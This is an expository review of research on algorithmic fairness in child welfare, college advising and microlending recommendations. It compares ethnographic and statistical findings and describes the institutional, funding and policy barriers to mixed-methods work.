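The teams did not achieve this by following the scores. They investigated as many families as before, and with or without the tool, children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than children with low ones. A hypothetical example shows how children could still be better off. Suppose 10 of 100 reported children are in danger and a team can investigate 30. If it chooses no better than chance, it reaches three of the ten. If better discussion helps it reach five, it still investigates 30 families.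 The two extra children may have ordinary scores, because the danger is new and the score reflects the past. In that case, the relation between scores and decisions will not change. The improvement is among the 70 children the team does not investigate, of whom five are in danger instead of seven.

Grimon and Mills found signs of this pattern. Uninvestigated children had fewer harmful hospital visits when the team had seen the scores, though the difference was only marginally significant. With the tool, investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it.

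The researchers then analyzed the notes that teams wrote during their discussions. When teams had the scores, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and about 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that teams with the score spent less effort piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. This explanation of the improvement is plausible but far from proven, because the differences are small and the researchers chose the word lists themselves.

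### Where the words and the numbers agree

In all three counties, workers treated the score as a summary of the past and weighed it against the new report. They do this in the Douglas County transcripts, Allegheny workers described doing it, and the Colorado trial found decisions that did not follow the scores. Both the trial and the Allegheny data indicate that software acting alone would probably have treated disadvantaged groups worse. Grimon and Mills estimate that an algorithm alone would have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than workers using it did.

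The evidence conflicts on whether the scores make a difference. Douglas County caseworkers said that a surprising score rarely changed their minds and that scores helped least in ambiguous cases. In Grimon and Mills' trial, nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, including those with uncertainty in the notes.

People may not notice how a number affects their attention, so asking them, or counting the decisions they reverse, could miss the effect. The procedure also differed, since the Douglas County teams opened the score after forming a view, whereas in the trial someone read it out before the team deliberated. A score may help more as a starting point for discussion than as a check at the end. Nobody has tested this, but a county could test it cheaply by randomly varying when teams see the score.

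Critics who did fieldwork warned that risk scores would worsen racial disparity by increasing the surveillance of minority families, but statistical studies have mostly found the opposite or no change.

- In Grimon and Mills' control group, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 points more likely to be investigated than other children at similar risk. With the tool, the rates were about equal. The whole trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.
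- In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home.
- Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest risk, with no sign of wider racial gaps.
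- Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties in eight states. Confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1% where agencies adopted such tools, and the fall was concentrated among Black, Hispanic and low-risk children.

These results are good evidence against the prediction that scores widen racial gaps when workers keep the final decision, but they do not answer every objection from the fieldwork. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) analyzed what caseworkers wrote about families and found that the child-welfare system itself put families at risk, because caseworkers watched parents too closely and gave them little say in decisions. A trial that counts investigations counts a respectful one and a frightening one the same way. The Douglas County transcripts and the Allegheny County call-center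 interviews cannot fill this gap, because they recorded only what workers said.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

Kelly McConvey and Shion Guha, who also worked on the child welfare ethnography, had already done fieldwork at the Canadian college whose student records McConvey and colleagues analyzed. They found that the college's data scientists could barely see how the software they had bought built its models, and could not change the algorithms it chose. They also found that advisers receive a list of students at risk and contact the people on it, so a struggling student who is not on the list gets no call.

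This earlier work shaped the later test by McConvey and colleagues. They built a replica of the college's model but changed only its outputs, because the college would face the same limit. They assumed that advisers could contact roughly 8% to 25% of students, and they counted errors by their effect on the adviser's list.

The table shows those errors for domestic and international students among the 42,138 records they held back for testing.

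| Correction | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed | Successful domestic students flagged | Successful international students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| One adjusted cut-off for everyone | 49.9% | 56.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Separate model for each group | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| Changing borderline predictions to favor one group | 38.4% | 58.2% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
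| Reversing predictions with a high "bias score" | 43.8% | 55.1% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Replacing predictions that seem to depend on group | 43.8% | 77.3% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Same share flagged in every group | 16.4% | 8.7% | 37.1% | 50.0% |

The last correction does best on demographic parity and misses the fewest struggling students, but it flags about half of all new students. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 people in the first weeks of term. A researcher who knew nothing about the advisers' workload might have recommended this correction.

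Two corrections meant to close the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students widened it. Both require a disadvantaged group as input, and the researchers' code used the smallest group. That was international students, although the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. The correction that replaces predictions changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their predicted success rate to 96%.

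The metric counts a prediction of success as a favorable result, but at the college that prediction takes a student off the adviser's list. With the correction, the share of struggling international students whom advisers would never hear about rose from 56% to 77%. The correction made the group look better off but left the members who needed help worse off, which is easy to miss without knowing how advisers use the list.

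McConvey and colleagues reran both corrections with a different rule, treating the group with the lowest predicted success as disadvantaged. The correction that changes borderline predictions then cut the gap in predicted success from 16 points to 9, but the share of struggling domestic students who were missed rose from 44% to 50%. The other correction changed nothing. The researchers do not claim that the new rule is right. They suggest that the college should work with students and staff to determine who is disadvantaged, and why.

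The results for men and women were also misleading. The "bias score" correction nearly equalized the share of successful students correctly predicted to succeed, at 99.8% for women and 99.5% for men. It did so by predicting success for almost everyone, which raised the share of struggling students who were missed from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. No method gave a reliable improvement for the 154 students whose gender was recorded as unknown, a category that combined non-binary students with missing answers.

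The replica may make different errors from the college's real software, so the exact percentages could be wrong for the college. A count of the students the real system flagged would have allowed a check, but the earlier fieldwork did not record one. The definition of success also came from the college, which counts a student who transfers to a university as a failure. Interviews with students who left would be a good way to find out how often that label is wrong.

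### Metrics from staff workshops at Kiva

At Kiva, a nonprofit that raises small loans for people with little access to banks, researchers asked staff to help choose the measures. About 2.1 million lenders have funded loans in 79 countries, usually $25 at a time. Software recommends loans to these lenders in search results and emails, so it affects which borrowers get noticed.

*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops, each split into two one-hour sessions, with nine Kiva employees from five departments. An earlier study had found that Kiva's employees understood fairness differently depending on whether they worked with borrowers, lenders or the local organizations that arrange the loans. In the workshops, employees first described a time when they had worried that something at work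 was unfair. They then planned fair search results for a new lender, about whom Kiva knows nothing, and fair emails for an existing lender, whose past choices it knows.

The researchers sorted the concerns using organizational justice, a theory that psychologists and management researchers developed to study how employers treat employees. The theory covers distributive justice (who gets what), procedural justice (how the decision is made), and interactional justice (how people are treated and represented in the process). Most fairness metrics cover only distributive justice. For instance, if Kiva funded equal shares of loans from two regions but presented borrowers in one of them as helpless, demographic parity would not detect the difference.

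The researchers used the workshops to draw up metrics for a planned dashboard, which Kiva's staff would use to discuss how to set up the recommendations. These metrics have a better claim to content validity than off-the-shelf ones because people who know the organization's conflicts helped define them. But no borrowers or lenders took part. Employees spoke for them, and even an employee who works with borrowers every day may misjudge what a borrower would call unfair. It is also too early to know whether the dashboard will change any decisions.

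### Before, alongside or afterwards

These studies did fieldwork before, alongside or after the quantitative work, and the timing limited what the fieldwork could contribute. Methodologists call these designs exploratory sequential, convergent and explanatory sequential, respectively.

Fieldwork that comes first can change what researchers measure. The Kiva workshops produced the metrics, and McConvey and colleagues learned from the Ontario fieldwork which errors to count and how many students advisers could help. Skipping this step can lead to misleading scores. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared a risk form that more than 30 US states had adopted with the notes of caseworkers who used it, and found that the scores did not match what the notes said about the families. But measures based on fieldwork can miss whatever the participants overlooked. A team can reduce this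 risk by including the people the system makes decisions about, or by checking the finished metrics with them.

Fieldwork done alongside a quantitative study can explain its results because both cover the same decisions. The Douglas County recordings were made during a randomized trial, and Grimon and Mills had notes from the discussions whose effects they measured. The recordings captured whole conversations but covered too few children to measure injuries, while Grimon and Mills could measure injuries but had only brief notes. A trial that recorded full discussions and tracked the same children's hospital visits could show whether the scores work by redirecting attention. Researchers would have to plan the recordings before the trial began.

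Fieldwork done after the analysis, such as the Allegheny interviews, helps researchers interpret unexpected results and is the easiest kind to add. But by then it is too late to change what was measured, and people may misremember, or come up with reasons for a pattern the researchers have just shown them. Their explanations are best treated as hypotheses to test on the records. If call screeners narrowed the racial gap by discounting old entries, the high-scoring children they chose not to investigate should have older records than those they did investigate. Allegheny County has the data to check this.

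## Why is it hard to combine qualitative and quantitative methods?

Allegheny County could test the call screeners' explanation, but it would need someone who understands how screeners read a file and someone who can analyze thousands of old records. They would also have to agree in advance on what result would confirm the explanation. Such collaborations are rarer than the enthusiasm for them suggests. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) counted 66 equity papers in human-computer interaction that used more than one kind of method, but only 25 of them combined qualitative with quantitative work. Most of the rest paired qualitative work with designing or building something.

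### What ten interviews can establish

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee, tired of colleagues dismissing small samples, said "you can still learn a lot from 10 people." Another, with a technical background, suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers.

Qualitative and quantitative researchers want different things from a sample. Suppose one in five caseworkers in a county ignores old entries in a family's file. A researcher who interviews ten caseworkers at random has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of meeting at least one who does this, and that person can explain why. But if two of the ten describe the habit, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A survey of 1,000 caseworkers would estimate the share to within 2 or 3 points, provided the researcher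 already knew to ask about old entries.

Statisticians and ethnographers also look for different kinds of explanation. A statistician usually wants to know how much an outcome changes when only one thing changes, while an ethnographer wants to know how people got from one step to the next. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a joint paper by computer scientists, statisticians, lawyers and social scientists, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) mention a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for picking the best program for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Comparing jobseekers' outcomes would reveal little effect, but not whether the caseworkers distrusted the tool, lacked time or knew something about local employers that the tool didn't take into account. An ethnographer in one office could find out why, but would not know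 whether that office was typical.

Quantitative and qualitative researchers also generalize differently. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, which the same paper cites, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A quantitative researcher would expect the same result for similar students elsewhere. A qualitative researcher would expect it wherever advisers have time to act on the data, and the Ontario college's advisers might not have that time.

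Even the standard for settling such disputes can favor one side. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a report by Liu, Raji and colleagues on a June 2024 workshop of the same name in Banff, Canada, describes how the computer scientist Ben Recht raised this problem. Recht accepted the psychologist Paul Meehl's decades-old conclusion that statistical prediction usually beats expert judgment in well-defined tasks. But he pointed out that "better on average" is itself a statistical standard, while the value of individual judgment appears in single cases that nobody can average.

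The disagreement is milder than the quotations suggest. Respondents in every discipline that Bo and colleagues compared said they would value doing more research with people than they currently do, and this gap was no larger for quantitative than for qualitative work. For serious risks that already exist, researchers who study technology in its social setting rated studies of people 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated benchmarks, and technical researchers rated them 0.42 points more useful. Most of the sample came from one conference that seeks out several disciplines, so researchers who avoid working across disciplines are probably underrepresented.

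### One word, two meanings

Statisticians call an estimate biased if its errors do not average out to zero. In everyday use, and in much of law and sociology, bias means prejudice or unfair treatment. The health-cost software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a statistician could call those predictions nearly unbiased. But it also passed over sicker Black patients, so a doctor could call it badly biased, even if both accepted every number in the audit.

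The word "structural" also has different meanings. Young used "structure" for the rules, resources and social positions that limited where Sandy could live. Ferrara applies "structural" to any system whose results depend heavily on how people or things are connected or compared, including social networks, rankings and a route planner that steers drivers away from certain shops. The meanings overlap, since Ferrara notes that networks carry old social divisions. But a computer scientist could publish a "structural" analysis of rankings without mentioning laws, schools or landlords.

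Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, used the same questions to analyze 45 reviews from software engineering and 25 texts from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness at least partly as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes results, and 19 treated it as a formal property of the software. Valença and de Souza Santos dropped one question for the human sciences, about which metrics researchers use to evaluate fairness, because it did not fit those texts.

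Their selection of texts exaggerates the contrast, because they looked for work on the social effects of algorithms and for critiques of engineers' approaches, which leaves out most quantitative sociology. Sociology is not hostile to metrics, and sociologists have used the dissimilarity index for decades.

Social scientists tend to question their measures earlier than machine-learning practitioners do. *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop* (Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz, 2018) describes a panel at Berkeley that compared the two groups. The panelists thought machine-learning practitioners rarely ask whether a variable captures the concept behind it, and mostly compare how a model performs on training and test data. "We validated the model" can therefore mean either that the model predicted arrests well in a new sample or that someone checked whether arrests are a good measure of crime.

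### What a variable leaves out

Programmers use abstraction, which means hiding details to keep a problem manageable. In 2019 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues described five "abstraction traps" that fairness researchers fall into when they hide too much. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarizes these traps.

- The framing trap is modeling only part of the system in which people want fairness. A college audit that starts with the application form leaves out the schools.
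- The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting its makers did not design it for. According to the joint paper, hospitals widely use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on outside data, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.
- The formalism trap is assuming that a formula can capture all of what people mean by fairness. Two groups of defendants may face equal error rates while neither has any way to challenge a score.
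- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the people around it, as when test-based scores encouraged teachers to teach to the test.
- The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best remedy may not involve technology. One Berkeley panelist argued that the unfairness of pretrial detention has much more to do with cash bail, which hurts poor defendants, than with the algorithms that advise judges.

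*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) finds the framing trap in studies that treat fairness and accuracy as goals to trade against each other. The health-cost data show how the framing can create this trade-off. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to find illness instead of expense, it selected more Black patients but was worse at finding costly ones. Fairness to Black patients therefore seems to reduce accuracy if accuracy means finding costly patients, but both improve if the goal is to find ill patients.

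*Qualitative Analysis for Human Centered AI* (2021) presents qualitative research as a way out of the traps. It helps, but qualitative researchers abstract too. When they label a passage "doubts the person who reported the family", they leave out most of what the caseworker said. A colleague can still go back to the transcript and dispute the label, but a developer who receives a column marked "alcohol: yes" cannot learn from it that the parents have been sober for two weeks.

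### Should anyone quantify structure?

Some scholars think the difficulty starts with representing social categories as variables at all. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) discusses an argument by Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who studies the ethics of information technology. Computer scientists naturally treat a person's race or gender as a value along a dimension of the data. Hoffmann objects that this hides how social and technical systems produce those categories, and that it reduces intersectionality to what a formal operation can represent, so that being a Black woman is treated as a combination of a race value and a gender value.

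The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, drawing on Young, argues that fairness metrics have the same limits as theories of distributive justice. The metrics measure who gets how much, but not who has the power to set the rules. For example, if the hiring software had recommended every group at the same rate, no metric would have shown a problem with judging job applicants by how they pop balloons. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that narrow mathematical definitions of fairness leave in place the conditions that cause much of the harm.

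*Algorithmic Reparation*, by two sociologists and a computer scientist, accuses fairness researchers of "algorithmic idealism", the assumption that society basically rewards merit and that removing errors will therefore make decisions just. Its main example is a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. Amazon left applicants' sex out of the data, but the tool learned from ten years of hiring in a company that employed mostly men, and it marked down degrees from women's colleges. Amazon tried to fix the problem but eventually gave up on the tool.

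A reparative version would use gender openly, raising the scores of women and non-binary applicants and adjusting further for race, age and disability. In courts, it might require a higher risk score before a judge treats a Black defendant as dangerous. *Algorithmic Reparation* says that a company or court that cannot accept this should not use machine learning for the decision. Reparation normally requires a culprit and a victim, so Young and others doubted that it suits structural injustice. The paper acknowledges this doubt and drops the requirement.

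The proposal still needs measurement. Suppose police arrest 60% of Black people who commit a new crime and 40% of white people who do. A Black defendant and a white defendant each have a 50% chance of committing another crime. A perfect predictor of arrest gives the Black defendant a score of 30% and the white defendant 20%, so a court that detains anyone above 25% will jail only the Black defendant. Raising the cut-off for Black defendants to 37.5% would treat equal risks of crime equally, but the court needs both arrest rates to calculate that cut-off. If the rate for Black people were really 45%, the right cut-off would be about 28%.

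At the Banff workshop, Solon Barocas, who studies fairness in machine learning, called such numbers "equivocal measures" because they are the product of how often something happens and how often anyone records it. A court that wanted to go beyond this correction and compensate for past injustice would also have to decide how much to compensate, and no data can settle that. It would also face legal limits on using race in such decisions, which *Algorithmic Reparation* lists among the barriers to its plan, along with likely public resistance.

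Rediet Abebe and colleagues took a middle position in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), arguing that computing can be useful even where it cannot solve a social problem. It can diagnose the problem, as the hospital audit did, or formalize it, which forces an agency to state what it is trying to predict. It can also rebut inflated claims by showing what a technology cannot do, as the impossibility theorems do for the promise of a score that is fair in every sense.

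Defenders of measurement add that institutions are rarely held accountable for harms that nobody has measured. *Algorithmic Reparation* itself gives good evidence of this. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, measured how often facial recognition products misclassified people by race and sex, and several companies then improved their products' accuracy for dark-skinned women. The American Civil Liberties Union relied on measured racial gaps in speech recognition when it complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Aon was marketing its hiring tests as free of bias.

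Better measurement can also serve harmful ends. The Berkeley panelists warned that making facial recognition more accurate for minorities could make surveillance easier. The League responded by publishing its audits and also joining a campaign to stop police from using the technology at all. Researchers can therefore quantify a harm without committing to repair the system that causes it. The critics have a stronger case when they object to treating the number as the whole injustice. Green makes the same point without rejecting measurement, by arguing for looking beyond a single decision.

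### Who does the research, and with what

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 at what is now the field's best-known conference. It labeled 61.3% as science or engineering and 29.7% as humanities, social sciences or arts. Interviews or similar qualitative methods were more common than quantitative empirical ones, appearing in 32.9% of papers compared with 18.9%.

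Only 23 papers used new empirical datasets, while 75 used existing ones. Of those 75, 13 used the COMPAS data and 14 used Adult Income, an extract from the 1994 US census whose subjects researchers cannot interview.

In a survey, members of the conference rated it 3.95 on a scale of 1 to 5 for exposing them to ideas from other fields, and 3.11 for how reviewers' varied backgrounds had affected the quality of reviewing. Only 60 of the 918 people invited responded, so these scores are rough.

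Across AI research, social scientists have become a smaller part of work on social questions. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, studied 101,919 AI papers posted on a public preprint server from 2014 to 2024. They trained a classifier to find sentences about ethical or social concerns and inferred authors' disciplines from their earlier publications.

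| Share of the total across all papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Societal sentences written by teams of computer scientists only | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Societal sentences written by teams with a social scientist or humanist | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Societal research questions posed by teams with a social scientist or humanist | 28.5% | 5.8% |

Teams with a social scientist or humanist still devoted more of their sentences to society, 20.9% on average compared with 7.8% for computer scientists alone. These mixed teams' share fell because computer scientists wrote so much. The decline is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows, because teams that also included a doctor or natural scientist went into a separate category, and sociologists who publish mainly in computing venues may count as computer scientists.

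### Time, credit and access

Bo and colleagues asked what kept researchers from studying people. Lack of time scored highest, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by funding at 2.3, while worries about careers and publication scored only about 1. One interviewee lost the grant for a study with human participants that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

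Interviews with ten senior computer scientists in Europe who study fairness suggest how those pressures work (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024, *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*). Projects lasted three to five years, and the researchers spent much of that time winning the next grant, keeping staff employed and reading the many new papers in their field. They usually had to produce a first paper before they could get funding, so they favored problems they could finish with the people and data they already had. They often ran out of time for studies with real users.

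Researchers sometimes kept only a thin version of the qualitative method. One professor sent doctoral students to partner organizations for "short ethnographic studies" that lasted several days and involved no formal training. Saxena and Guha, by comparison, drew on two years in one child welfare agency. Another researcher who wanted to know what users thought of a system asked colleagues to stand in for them. Bo and colleagues call the superficial inclusion of people in a study "human-washing", because it creates an appearance of validity. The European researchers' shortcuts seem to come more from overwork than from any wish to mislead, but a reader of the finished paper could not easily tell the difference.

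Sharing credit across disciplines can be hard. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) describes an HIV prevention project in which AI researchers wrote the algorithm and a social work team ran and funded the program in drop-in centers. The social workers had known the centers for years, and without them there would have been nowhere to use the algorithm. The AI researcher was grateful that the partner was happy to publish in computer science venues. A social worker whose promotion depended on publishing in social work journals might not have been happy to do so. *Algorithmic Reparation* adds that computer scientists and social scientists often differ in pay and power.

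Some researchers leave as soon as they have their data. *Reciprocal Collaboration* (2026) uses the environmental science term "parachute" for academics who arrive in a place, tell the locals what their problems are, suggest something too general and go home. It also cites a collaboration between biomedical researchers and social scientists that seemed successful but that participants found "unsatisfactory", partly because they seemed to be speaking different languages.

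Companies control much of what both qualitative and quantitative researchers need. Fahimi's interviewees depended on banks, insurers and credit agencies for realistic data, and these partners set limits in return. One bank would not pay to build and maintain the several credit models that the researchers thought borrowers should have. An insurer took an interest in fairness partly to influence any future law on it. The Ontario college could not change the software it had bought. Statisticians can sometimes build a replica of a closed system, as McConvey and colleagues did, but ethnographers still need access to the real workplace.

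### Washington since 2025

Much US research on inequality relies on federal money and data, and the Trump administration has withdrawn some of both. In February 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency took down EJScreen, a public map that combined pollution figures with residents' income and race. A coalition called Public Environmental Data Partners soon put a copy online, which preserves the old figures, but volunteers cannot run the surveys needed to update them.

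That April the National Science Foundation began canceling grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion or to misinformation, and it ended more than a thousand within weeks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) also canceled many grants. A federal judge ruled against the NIH cancellations in June, but in August the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let them take effect while the litigation continued. It reasoned that researchers probably had to seek the money in a different court.

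On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules against neutral policies with unequal effects. According to the order, the disparate-impact doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits, which would itself be discrimination. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its civil rights rules for organizations that receive its funding.

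The Civil Rights Act still lets workers sue over unjustified hiring rules with unequal effects, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But workers who sue without a federal agency's help have to pay for the statistics. The changes also weaken one of the arguments for measurement, because the results make an institution accountable only if someone with authority is willing to act on them.

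### What worked at Banff

The Banff workshop brought together 35 experts in machine learning, statistics, law and the social sciences. One of the organizers was Lydia Liu, whose lending model showed that a fairness rule can hurt the borrowers it is meant to help. In one of two talks about the same court, Eli Ben-Michael presented a trial that randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding on bail. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge. It also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white than for white arrestees.

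The sociologist Simone Zhang had done fieldwork at that site on how judges discussed the recommendations. Zhang observed someone other than the judge in the trial, so the notes cannot explain that judge's decisions. Together, though, the two studies can suggest what to look for in the next trial.

Hundreds of researchers tried to predict how the lives of people in a decades-long study would turn out. Matthew Salganik and collaborators then combined qualitative and quantitative methods more closely by interviewing 40 families from that study and using the interviews alongside a mathematical breakdown of prediction error, which separates errors that more data could fix from errors that no model could avoid with the facts available. They concluded that many life outcomes will stay hard to predict, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. The interviews could help explain the prediction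 errors because the families came from the same study, a connection that researchers lose when they interview whoever is available.

The joint paper grew out of the workshop, and its 35 provisional authors include people who disagree in print, such as Lily Hu, who questions whether anyone can vary race while holding everything else fixed, and Kosuke Imai, who develops statistical methods for estimating racial disparities. They did not settle that dispute, but they agreed on a question that both kinds of researcher can work on, namely what changes when an institution starts using a prediction.

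The paper takes an idea from the researchers Johnson and Zhang that shows how qualitative and quantitative work can fit together. The "bureaucratic counterfactual" is what an office would do without the software. A statistician needs it as the comparison group, but the office usually already has its own way of making decisions. Housing agencies without a predictive model, for instance, rank applicants by categories that mix local ties, health needs and old ideas about who deserves help. Someone has to read the rules and watch the staff to find out what the comparison is before a trial can measure whether the software improves on it.

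The paper's organizers had planned to publish it by the end of 2024, but the September 2025 version was still a working paper without a final author list.
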